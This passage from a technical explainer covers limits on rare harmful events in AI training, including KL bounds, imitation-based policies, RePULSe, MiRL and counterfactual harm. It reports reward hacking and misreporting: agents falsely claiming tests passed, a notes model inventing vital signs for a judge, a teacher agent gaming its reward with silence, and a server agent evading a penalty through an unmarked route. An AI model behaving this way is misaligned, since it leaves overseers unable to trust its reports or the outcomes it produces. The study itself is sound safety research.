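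The guarantee also limited how much training could improve the policy. At α = 1.12, successful runs were about 2 percent shorter than the base policy's, compared with 14 percent at α = 100 for the robot trained within the limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses data from a safe policy to calibrate how aggressively a new one may act within a chosen risk tolerance.

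### Limiting the average change

Developers of language models more often limit an average, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P′(τ) × ln(P′(τ) / P(τ))

This is the average logarithm of the weight over the new policy's runs, measured in units called nats. Grouping trajectories can never increase the divergence, so sorting them into just two groups, bad and good, gives

D ≥ p′ × ln(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) × ln((1 − p′) / (1 − p)).

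The bound is the largest p′ that satisfies this inequality. A simpler but slightly looser bound is p′ ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

For rare events, a limit on the average is far weaker than the same limit on every run. The table shows how high an initial probability of one in a million could rise under each limit.

| Limit in nats | If it applies to every run | If it applies to the average |
|---|---|---|
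| 1 | 0.0000027 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.76 |

Under the first kind of limit, set at 10 nats, no run can become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. Under the second, the bad runs can become 760,000 times as likely, because the good runs bring the average down. These increases are possible even though 10 nats is only 0.02 nats per token for an answer of 500 tokens. Because a language model generates every token of its answer, some policy reaches the values in the last column. In environments where the run also depends on chance, there may be no such policy.

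The divergence bound can still be tighter than the ratio bound when a policy has changed very little overall. For the server agent with the doubled deletion rate, D is about 0.0012 nats, which gives a bound of 0.0041. This is much closer to the true value of 0.0035 than the ratio bound of 0.014. If the divergence is finite, an event with initial probability zero also stays impossible.

Developers usually subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward. If training maximises the average of a reward f minus D/β, and the policy controls everything that happens in a run, the best new distribution is proportional to P(τ) × e^(βf(τ)). (A larger β means a weaker penalty. This β is unrelated to the confidence level in *SPoRt*.) When f is higher by γ on every bad run than on every good one, training multiplies the odds of the event by e^(βγ). With βγ = 15, the probability of the event rises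 from one in a million to 0.77. If f is lower by γ on the bad runs, the odds fall by the same factor.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give an example in which a language model answers trivia questions after the user suggests a wrong answer. The model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time. With a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, the best distribution at β = 4 was wrong 37.7 percent of the time.

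Dandapanthula and colleagues also trained a model to write clinical notes, using an AI judge that rewarded completeness. Before training, another model revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes. Notes from the base model rarely showed the judge's main fault, rewarding invented vital signs. When those notes were used, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 percent after training. When the researchers instead drew the eight notes from a distribution designed to cover what the model might write after training, the share fell to 1.0 percent. A separate model, rather than physicians, identified the invented vital signs.

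An average can also hide a decline on a few examples, so *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses a chance constraint to limit the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes a model worse.

### Staying close to an imitation

All these bounds depend on the event's probability under the base policy. For language models, that policy is usually a network trained to predict human text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an agent close to such a network may not keep it close to the people the network imitates.

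Suppose the server agent imitates an operator who never deletes uncopied data but otherwise acts as the agent does. Training an imitator keeps the divergence from the operator to the imitation small. Before a backup exists, giving deletion a probability of 0.001 instead of zero adds only about 0.001 nats per step to this divergence. The divergence from the imitation to the operator is infinite, because the imitation can do something the operator never does. Retraining could then make the agent certain to delete uncopied data while moving it only 6.3 nats from the imitation.

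A better imitator would give deletion a lower probability, but Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal one still gives some weight to reward-seeking behavior. Their imitator considers every computable policy the human might be following and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For a program that predicts the human well, there is a somewhat longer one that makes the same predictions until some event E first occurs, then switches to pursuing the agent's reward. Until E occurs, the past data fit both programs equally well, so if the switch adds Δ bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one.

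An agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue nearly the highest possible reward, with a total divergence of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. This holds regardless of how the human would have behaved. Δ is small if the reward and E are both simple to describe. More training data helps very little, because it only rules out switches triggered by events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

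The theorem shows that such policies exist, but a bad outcome occurs only if the highest-reward behaviour is harmful, the limit on divergence is loose enough to allow the switch, and training produces such a policy. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, and real language models only loosely resemble it.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. In some experiments the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 nats over a 256-token conversation, and in others by at most 20.

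At both budgets, the agents learned to send empty messages much of the time. If the student also replied with an empty message, the reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agents used most of their budget on the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used little of the budget. A language model that compared transcripts preferred the original teacher in 85 percent of pairs against the 10-nat agent and 89 percent against the 20-nat agent.

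Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they argue that the agent probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often such conversations occur. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour that is unlikely under its base policy while keeping its KL divergence from that policy small. It does not test whether the highest-reward behaviour is generally simple, and silence is a mild failure.

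One proposal is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the human gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the human is among the plausible ones, the imitator gives no probability to anything the human would never do, so limiting how far a policy can diverge from the imitator works as intended. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

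### Why unseen events give training nothing to correct

Developers can also train against the event directly by penalising it. Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models with rewards, run the agent, then adjust its parameters to make high-scoring runs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The gradient of the event probability, meaning the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest, is

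∇p = E[B(τ) × ∇ ln P(τ)].

Training estimates this average from a batch of runs and updates the policy in the opposite direction. Good runs contribute zero, so if the batch has no bad runs, the estimate is zero and the size of the penalty has no effect on that update.

For the server agent, 89 percent of batches of 64 runs contain no bad run. If training reduces the event probability to one in a million, only about one batch in 15,600 will contain a bad run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that an unseen output's probability can still fall indirectly, when training makes other outputs more likely or penalises similar ones. But those updates don't depend on whether the unseen output is bad, so they could equally raise its probability.

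When bad runs do appear, the gradient estimate is noisy. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if the reward is nonzero only on an event of probability ε, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient from one run is at most √ε. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of runs averaged, so a penalty on the server agent's event needs at least 572 runs before the signal matches the noise.

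Even with a perfect estimate of the gradient, training can still be slow to reduce the probability of a rare bad event. Language models give each possible token a score and convert the scores to probabilities with a function called the softmax. In the simplest case, with one decision and a separate score for each action, following the exact gradient of a penalty lowers a rare action's probability at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that probability. Each halving therefore takes twice as long as the one before.

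*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for a single prompt and a simple class of softmax policies. If two reward functions differ only on outputs with a low enough initial probability, training on either one with exact gradients gives nearly the same policy. The probability threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

The same result implies that mistaken rewards for very rare outputs are nearly harmless in a short training run. This is consistent with the large increases that Dandapanthula and colleagues describe, because their formula gives the policy that training would eventually reach at the optimum, while Shang and colleagues describe early training. The invented vital signs also already appeared in 1.6 percent of notes, often enough for training to encounter them.

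### Training on the event itself

RePULSe, Zhao and colleagues' method, generates bad outputs so that training can suppress them. It trains a second language model, the proposal, to favour outputs that have a low reward but are still fairly likely under the main model. At each step, the main model learns from its own outputs in the usual way. RePULSe also samples outputs from the proposal, reweights them as in importance sampling, and lowers the main model's probability of producing them. The proposal continues to learn as the main model changes. Its training objective favours covering many kinds of bad output, because any kind that the proposal never produces would go uncorrected.

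In a small test, a model completed "This man is a" with two tokens, and the bad event was an output containing any word from a list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the event's probability almost exactly. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first, then barely at all. RePULSe reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

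They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them designed to provoke bad outputs. RePULSe again gave a better trade-off between average reward and the share of bad outputs, even though it made half as many updates to the main model to keep the total number of samples the same. An output counted as bad if it scored below a threshold on the reward model used in training, so these tests do not show whether the method also reduces harm that the reward model misses.

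The method did worse than ordinary training with twice as many passes through the data when the main model was still improving quickly. A model that already behaves well may also produce too few bad outputs for the proposal to learn from. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable proposal would be a harmful model if someone stole or released it.

In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) make bad behaviour common in training by starting runs just before it. They first ran a 4-billion-parameter agent, which works through a computer's command line, on 2,017 tasks while another model flagged its mistakes. Eight kinds of mistake, such as falsely claiming that tests had passed, accounted for 52 percent of the 12,746 flagged steps. They then recreated the situations just before some of these steps and let the agent continue. A run earned a reward only if it completed the task and a model judge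 found that the agent's next five steps avoided the original mistake.

Tian and colleagues chose four of the eight mistakes and prepared 20 new situations for each. They ran the agent 16 times from every situation, before and after training. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had also judged the training runs, and Qwen3.8-27B each assessed the results. Averaged over the four mistakes, the rate fell by 43 to 57 percent, depending on the judge. The table shows the results for false claims about tests. It also includes TMax-4B, an agent that started from the same model but was trained only on whether it completed its tasks.

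| Judge | Before training | After MiRL | TMax-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.7% | 8.1% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29.8% | 11.7% | 28.4% |

The agreement between the judges makes it less likely that the agent only learned to satisfy Gemini. But Qwen had flagged the original mistakes, so it was not completely independent of the method either. Training on task completion alone raised the rate of one mistake, printing a binary file as text, from 4.1 to 21.9 percent. With MiRL the rate stayed at about 5 percent.

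These rates measure the chance of a mistake in situations where the agent had made it before, not the probability of the event from the start of a run. That probability also depends on how often the agent gets into such situations, which training may change. Tian and colleagues trained the agent only once, and 20 situations per mistake is a small sample.

Even when runs started close to the mistake, some gave no training signal. The agent learned by comparing 16 runs from the same situation, and in 42 percent of these groups every run earned zero. The method also depends on observing the mistake at least once. Tian and colleagues used about 4,000 runs to find mistakes. In that many runs, the server agent would delete uncopied data about seven times, but an event with a probability of one in a million would have a 0.4 percent chance of appearing at all.

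## What a yes-or-no event over one trajectory leaves out

Lowering the probability of the bad event B makes an agent safer only to the extent that B covers the outcomes people want to avoid. B has two values and depends only on the record of a single run, so it leaves out some differences between outcomes and everything outside that record. Designers can often fill these gaps, but only with more data or further assumptions.

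### Severity and near misses

B is 1 whether the server agent deletes one uncopied file or a million. It is 0 if the agent tries to delete an uncopied file but a locked disk happens to block the command.

One repair is to define several events of increasing severity, such as losing at least one file, at least a thousand and at least a million. If X is the number of files lost in a run, the probabilities of all such events also give the average loss:

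E[X] = P(X ≥ 1) + P(X ≥ 2) + P(X ≥ 3) + …

The probabilities of losing at least one file, at least two files, and so on add up to the expected number of files lost, because a run that loses five files belongs to exactly the first five of these events. The most severe events are the hardest to measure. If one in a hundred of the server agent's bad runs destroys at least a thousand files, such a loss has a probability of about 0.0000175. Estimating that probability with a relative error of 10 percent takes 5.7 million ordinary runs, compared with 57,100 for the probability of a bad run. Near misses are usually more common and easier to count, but a fall in near misses doesn't guarantee a fall in disasters.

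Another repair is to give each run a signed margin instead of a yes or no. This margin is called robustness in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. It is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the distance from the limit. If a robot must never tilt a container by more than 15 degrees, the robustness of a run is 15 minus the largest tilt. A run that peaks at 3 degrees scores 12, one that peaks at 14 scores 1, and one that peaks at 20 scores −5.

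In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) train agents on rewards derived from robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks a rule. They note that in a random environment, the policy with the highest average margin may not be the one that satisfies the rule most often. Suppose a robot arm must stay below 15 degrees. An arm that always peaks at 14 degrees has an average margin of 1 degree and never breaks the rule. An arm that peaks at 3 degrees in 90 percent of runs and at 20 degrees in the rest has an average margin of 10.3 degrees, but it breaks the rule in one run in ten.

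A high average still guarantees something. A violating run contributes at most zero to the average, and a satisfying run contributes at most the largest possible margin, so

P(rule satisfied) ≥ average margin / largest possible margin.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove a version of this bound for their full reward. With a largest margin of 15, it guarantees that the second arm satisfies the rule in at least 69 percent of runs and the first arm in at least 7 percent. The true figures are 90 percent for the second arm and 100 percent for the first.

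A margin based on the worst moment also gives an agent no reason to recover from a violation, because nothing it does later can reduce the largest tilt so far. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty for each further step in violation, which again raises the question of how large the penalty should be.

### Harm as a comparison

Even a precise measure of severity describes only what happened, but whether an agent harmed someone may also depend on what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients.

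| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | cures 60%, does nothing for 40% | cures 80%, kills 20% |
| Patients who die | 20% | 20% |
| Patients who live but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who die but would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% |

If the bad event is the patient's death, both treatments have an event probability of 0.2. Yet only the second kills people who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues define the expected harm of an action by comparing its outcome with that of a default action, here no treatment:

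harm = E[max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)]

The benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility, which is 0.3 for both treatments, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no preference between them. If the agent subtracts expected harm, with a weight of 1, from each treatment's expected utility, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

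No function of the run alone can measure this harm. When a patient takes Treatment 2 and dies, the record is the same whether or not the patient would have recovered untreated. A more detailed record may help predict whether the patient would have recovered, but it can't settle the question, because the untreated run never took place. A clinical trial can't settle it either, because no patient both receives and goes without the treatment. If half of untreated patients live and a fifth of treated patients die, then anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of all patients could be people who would die with the treatment but live without it. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the tightest bounds of this kind that the patients' known characteristics allow. It also warns that a change with no average effect can still hurt a sizeable group.

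In a simulator, designers can replay a run with a different policy. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) uses such replays to train simulated vehicles, some of which start in positions where a crash is unavoidable. No policy can meet an ordinary constraint from such a start, and an algorithm that raises the penalty after each violation will keep raising it until training becomes unstable. The paper's method instead simulates a default policy, such as full braking, from each state the vehicle reaches, using the same random disturbances for four or five steps and a learned estimate for the rest. A violation counts as harm only to the extent that it is worse than the default policy's.

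The tests used a rover on a track with uncertain friction and a tractor parking a trailer. The table shows how often the trained vehicles caused harm in this sense.

| Constraint in training | Rover | Tractor-trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint (better of two versions) | 4% | 16% |
| Probability of harm | 2% | 17% |
| Amount of harm | 5% | 11% |

For the trailer, violations counted for more at higher speeds. Avoiding all harm could require exactly the maximum braking, which the policy rarely chose because it drew its actions from a bell curve. Vaskov and colleagues say this is why the yes-or-no version of harm did worse than the graded one for the trailer. The extra simulation added 5 percent to training time for the rover and 25 percent for the trailer, and it would add more if the environment were slower to simulate.

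The method also depends on the default policy. Trained vehicles avoided a violation in up to 9 percent of trailer tests where the default policy did not. If a vehicle crashes from one of those starting points, the comparison may show no harm even though the crash was avoidable.

Outside a simulator, people may disagree about the default. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. An alert would give its driver, Bob, up to ten seconds to respond, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and Bob is hurt. He would have been injured much more severely if the car had done nothing. Bob says that, if alerted, he would have swerved around the obstacle unharmed. The car helped him if the default is doing nothing, but harmed him if the default is the outcome he says he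 could have achieved. Beckers and colleagues define harm by comparing outcomes with a default level of utility, and they regard such disagreement as a feature of their definition because it shows what the parties are disputing.

If the default changes from one comparison to the next, the comparisons can also form a cycle. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct an example with three options for latent tuberculosis and rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

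| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

If a patient's outcomes under the three options are independent, strong antibiotics beat no treatment for 58 percent of patients, and weak antibiotics beat strong ones for 58 percent, but no treatment beats weak antibiotics for 69 percent. A doctor who always switches to the option that helps more patients than it harms will therefore end up back at the first option. Dependence between the outcomes could turn the first two comparisons into ties but could not reverse any of the three.

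Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which can't produce a circular ranking. The harm-adjusted score of Richens and colleagues can't either if the default stays fixed, because each option then has a single number. Designers must then defend using the same default for every decision.

### Responsibility

Comparing outcomes with a default can also miss harm that the agent causes. In Herlau (2022), *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, an agent goes camping in a dry forest. It earns 10 for camping at a safe site and 20 for camping at an unsafe one. The unsafe site is easier to reach, but the agent's campfire there will burn down the forest. An arsonist will burn down the forest anyway. The event "the forest burns" therefore has probability 1 under every policy, and neither site makes the final outcome worse than the default of staying at home.

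Herlau uses a theory of actual causation to say that the unsafe campfire still caused the fire. The theory lets us consider the case where the arsonist did not act, in which the unsafe campfire would have burned down the forest and the safe one would not have. Herlau's method counts a fire against the agent only to the extent that the agent is to blame for one of the fire's causes.

| Choice | Reward for camping | Total with −100 for any fire | Total with −100 for fires the agent causes |
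|---|---|---|---|
| No camping | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Safe site | 10 | −90 | 10 |
| Unsafe site | 20 | −80 | −80 |

Penalizing any fire makes the unsafe site score highest, while penalizing only a fire the agent causes makes the safe site score highest. In Herlau's experiments on this example, the agent learned to avoid causing the fire.

The method requires someone to draw a causal diagram of the situation and connect it to the environment's states. When the record shows who lit the fire, a simpler fix is to define B as "the agent's campfire burns the forest". Such a rule is harder to write when several parties each contribute a little to the harm. A similar problem arises when the harm depends on chance, as with the silent backup failures that Christiano's oracle would not flag.

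### Effects outside the record

Herlau's example has a further complication. Camping at the unsafe site burns the forest and ends the run before the arsonist acts. If the bad event were "the arsonist starts a fire", its recorded probability would be 0 at the unsafe site and 1 at the safe one, so training against it would teach the agent to burn the forest first. Herlau avoids this by asking whether an action brings an event forward. In its basic form, the measure of blame is

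1 − (expected time to the event after the action) / (longest expected time that any action allows).

An action that brings a fire forward from 100 steps away to 10 has a blame of 0.9. An action that ends the run before the arsonist can act has no blame for the arson, because it doesn't make the arsonist act any sooner.

Many harms appear only after a run has ended. If some of the server agent's backups become unreadable within a month, deletions that looked safe will turn out to have lost data, but the three-step records will not include that loss. Testers can follow a random sample of runs for a month, but this delays the results, and other people and programs also change the server during that month, making it harder to tell which losses the agent caused. Designers can instead flag an early sign of harm, such as scheduling a deletion for midnight, but this covers only the delayed harms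 they foresee.

A record can also omit the harm altogether. If the server agent emails private files to a stranger and the log contains only disk operations, testers cannot detect the leak from the log, however many runs they record. They need a second source of information, such as the mail server's log, for at least a sample of runs.

### Properties of many runs

Some requirements cannot be checked from a single run, even with a complete record of it. Suppose an agent knows a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs a bit that outsiders can see. A safe agent outputs the result of a fair coin toss. One leaky agent outputs the secret, and another outputs its opposite. Anyone who knows how either leaky agent works can work out the secret from its output.

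| Secret, output | Coin | Copy | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

Every probability in the "Coin" column is the average of the other two in its row. The probability of an event is a sum of such entries, so for any B,

P(B = 1 for coin) = ½ × P(B = 1 for copy) + ½ × P(B = 1 for opposite).

For any event the designers choose, at least one leaky agent therefore has a probability of that event no higher than the safe agent's. That leaky agent will meet any upper limit on the probability that the safe agent meets.

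Comparing groups of runs solves this problem. The coin-tossing agent outputs 1 with probability one half whether the secret is 0 or 1, while each leaky agent outputs 1 with probability 0 for one value of the secret and probability 1 for the other.

Detecting unequal treatment requires the same kind of comparison. The server agent's event probability of 0.00175 could apply to every customer, or it could be 0.0035 for half of them and zero for the others. A single bad run would look the same in either case. Testers can tell the cases apart only if they know which groups to compare and collect enough runs from each.

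*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such requirements their name. An ordinary property is a set of allowed runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, each represented by the set of runs it can produce. "The mean response time in each run is below one second" is an ordinary property, because a monitor can check each run separately. "The mean response time over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

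Designers can turn some hyperproperties back into yes-or-no events by judging several runs as a group. For example, one security rule requires any two runs that start out looking the same to an outsider to keep looking the same. A program can check this by running two copies of the agent side by side and marking the pair if an outsider could tell them apart. The methods for single runs then apply to pairs, but the number of states is squared. This doesn't work for a limit on the mean response time over all runs, because enough faster runs could always offset any fixed number of slow ones.

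Restricting an agent can also make it violate a hyperproperty that it used to satisfy. If an agent never produces a bad run, removing some of its options can't make one possible, because every remaining run was already possible. But a hyperproperty depends on the whole set of possible runs, and removing runs changes that set. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A later version that always outputs the secret bit reveals it, although the first version could have produced each of the same runs. Retraining that only narrows an agent's behaviour can therefore introduce a leak.

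*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes one logic for these requirements, HyperLTL, which extends temporal logic to relate several runs to one another. HyperLTL can express many rules about information leaks, but there are many hyperproperties it cannot express. *HypRL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to hyperproperties.

### Harms that accumulate

Runs can also cause harm together even when each is harmless on its own. For example, ten conversations that each reveal one digit of a ten-digit password might all comply with a rule against revealing passwords.

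*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a proposed AI system that would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The designers choose a yes-or-no harmful event H. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail estimates how much the release would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of H, compared with withholding the answer. If the estimated increase is at least α, the guardrail withholds the answer. A separate limit, A_safe, applies to the increase over the whole deployment.

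Bengio and colleagues point out that the first limit doesn't guarantee the second, because many acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect. Suppose H starts with a probability of one in a million, and each answer adds just under 0.01 to its log-odds. One answer raises the probability only to about 1.01 in a million. If the increases add up, a thousand answers raise the log-odds by almost 10 and the probability to about 2 percent.

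If the number of answers is limited, the designers can divide the total allowed increase among them. To keep the total below 1 over a thousand answers, they would allow each answer an increase of at most 0.001. This makes the guardrail ten times stricter, so it may withhold many useful answers. The calculation also assumes that the separate increases add up in a known way. Bengio and colleagues say the designers of a real system would have to establish this.

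Designers can also treat the whole deployment as one trajectory, which makes H an ordinary event again. But its probability is then harder to measure, because a thousand short runs become a single long one. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that damages users' mental health through a long series of replies, each of which the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe. To estimate how often this happens, testers would need to observe or simulate many users' complete relationships with the chatbot.

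### Events nobody listed

All these repairs apply only to harms that somebody has thought of. If the designers never considered that the server agent might publish its backups online, they have no estimate of how likely that is, and they cannot infer one from a low probability of deleting uncopied data.

Designers can reverse the definition by listing what the agent may do and counting everything else as bad. For the server agent, the list could include backing up to a private disk, waiting, and deleting data after a backup. Publishing a backup would then count as bad even if nobody had foreseen it, but so would any harmless action missing from the list, such as compressing a log file. If even 1 percent of otherwise good runs included such an action, false alarms would far outnumber the bad runs, as they do with an imperfect judge. A permitted action could also cause harm in a way nobody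 expected.

Software can also revise a specification using an agent's experience. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which starts with a rule specifying which regions an agent must reach, in what order, and which it must avoid. The rule is a yes-or-no function of the trajectory, where "yes" means success. If the trained agent succeeds too rarely at some stage, AutoSpec examines sample runs and tries a series of changes to the rule. Ambadkar and colleagues tested the changes separately in simulated buildings.

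| Flaw | Change to the specification | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target region includes a blocked room | Keep only the part of the target that successful runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Forbid the area around the last ten states of failed runs | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long to learn in one piece | Add a waypoint from the middle of successful runs | 20% | 90% |
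| The goal is out of reach from some starts | Keep the starting states that led to success | 40% | 80% |

Another procedure adds an alternative route when the direct one is blocked. In a building with 100 rooms, a combination of changes raised the success rate from near zero to about 60 percent. AutoSpec could not help a different learning algorithm that spread its exploration over all stages at once, because the agent never completed the later stages and there were no successful runs to learn from. On randomly generated buildings, the success rate rose from about 20 to 60 percent, and average computing time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds.

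These results show that software can repair rules that are too vague to learn from, but they are much weaker evidence that it can find harms the rules omit. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the revised rule also satisfies the original, so a revision can mark more runs as bad but never fewer. A revision might rule out an unlisted harm by accident, but AutoSpec learns from success and failure under the original rule. If the server agent published its backups in every successful run, AutoSpec would use those runs as examples to follow.

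### Gaming the definition

Unlisted events become more dangerous when designers train against the listed one. Suppose that in a further 0.000175 of runs, the server agent moves the only copy of the data to a temporary folder, which another program empties at midnight. B doesn't mark this loss because it marks only deletions by the agent. Suppose also that a large penalty removes the marked deletions, and that training makes every other run that frees disk space about 1,100 times as likely relative to runs that don't.

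| Kind of run | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes uncopied data (marked) | 0.00175 | 0 |
| Moves the only copy to the temporary folder (unmarked) | 0.000175 | 0.075 |
| Deletes data after a backup | 0.00125 | 0.535 |
| Frees no space | 0.997 | 0.390 |

The event probability falls to zero while the share of runs that lose data rises from 0.19 to 7.5 percent. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because the agent earns reward for freeing space in any way, and the penalty removes only one of the harmful ways.

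Dandapanthula and colleagues (2026) saw a similar process in a real language model. They trained a clinical-notes model that invented more vital signs when its judge rewarded completeness. The experiment is only indirect evidence about B, because the fault was in the reward and not in the definition of a bad event, but training can exploit gaps in B in the same way.

Bengio and colleagues write that defining harm in a way that withstands optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. They therefore use H only in the guardrail and their safety analysis, and train the system without rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. Designers who do the same with an ordinary agent give up the most direct way to reduce the event's probability.

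Designers can compromise by training on one definition and testing with another that training never uses. For the server agent, the training penalty could apply to deletions, while the test could check a month later whether the data still exist anywhere. That test would catch the temporary-folder trick. But it becomes less useful each time designers use it to choose between agents. If they train twenty versions and keep the one with the best test result, they also favour any version that causes harm in a way the test misses.
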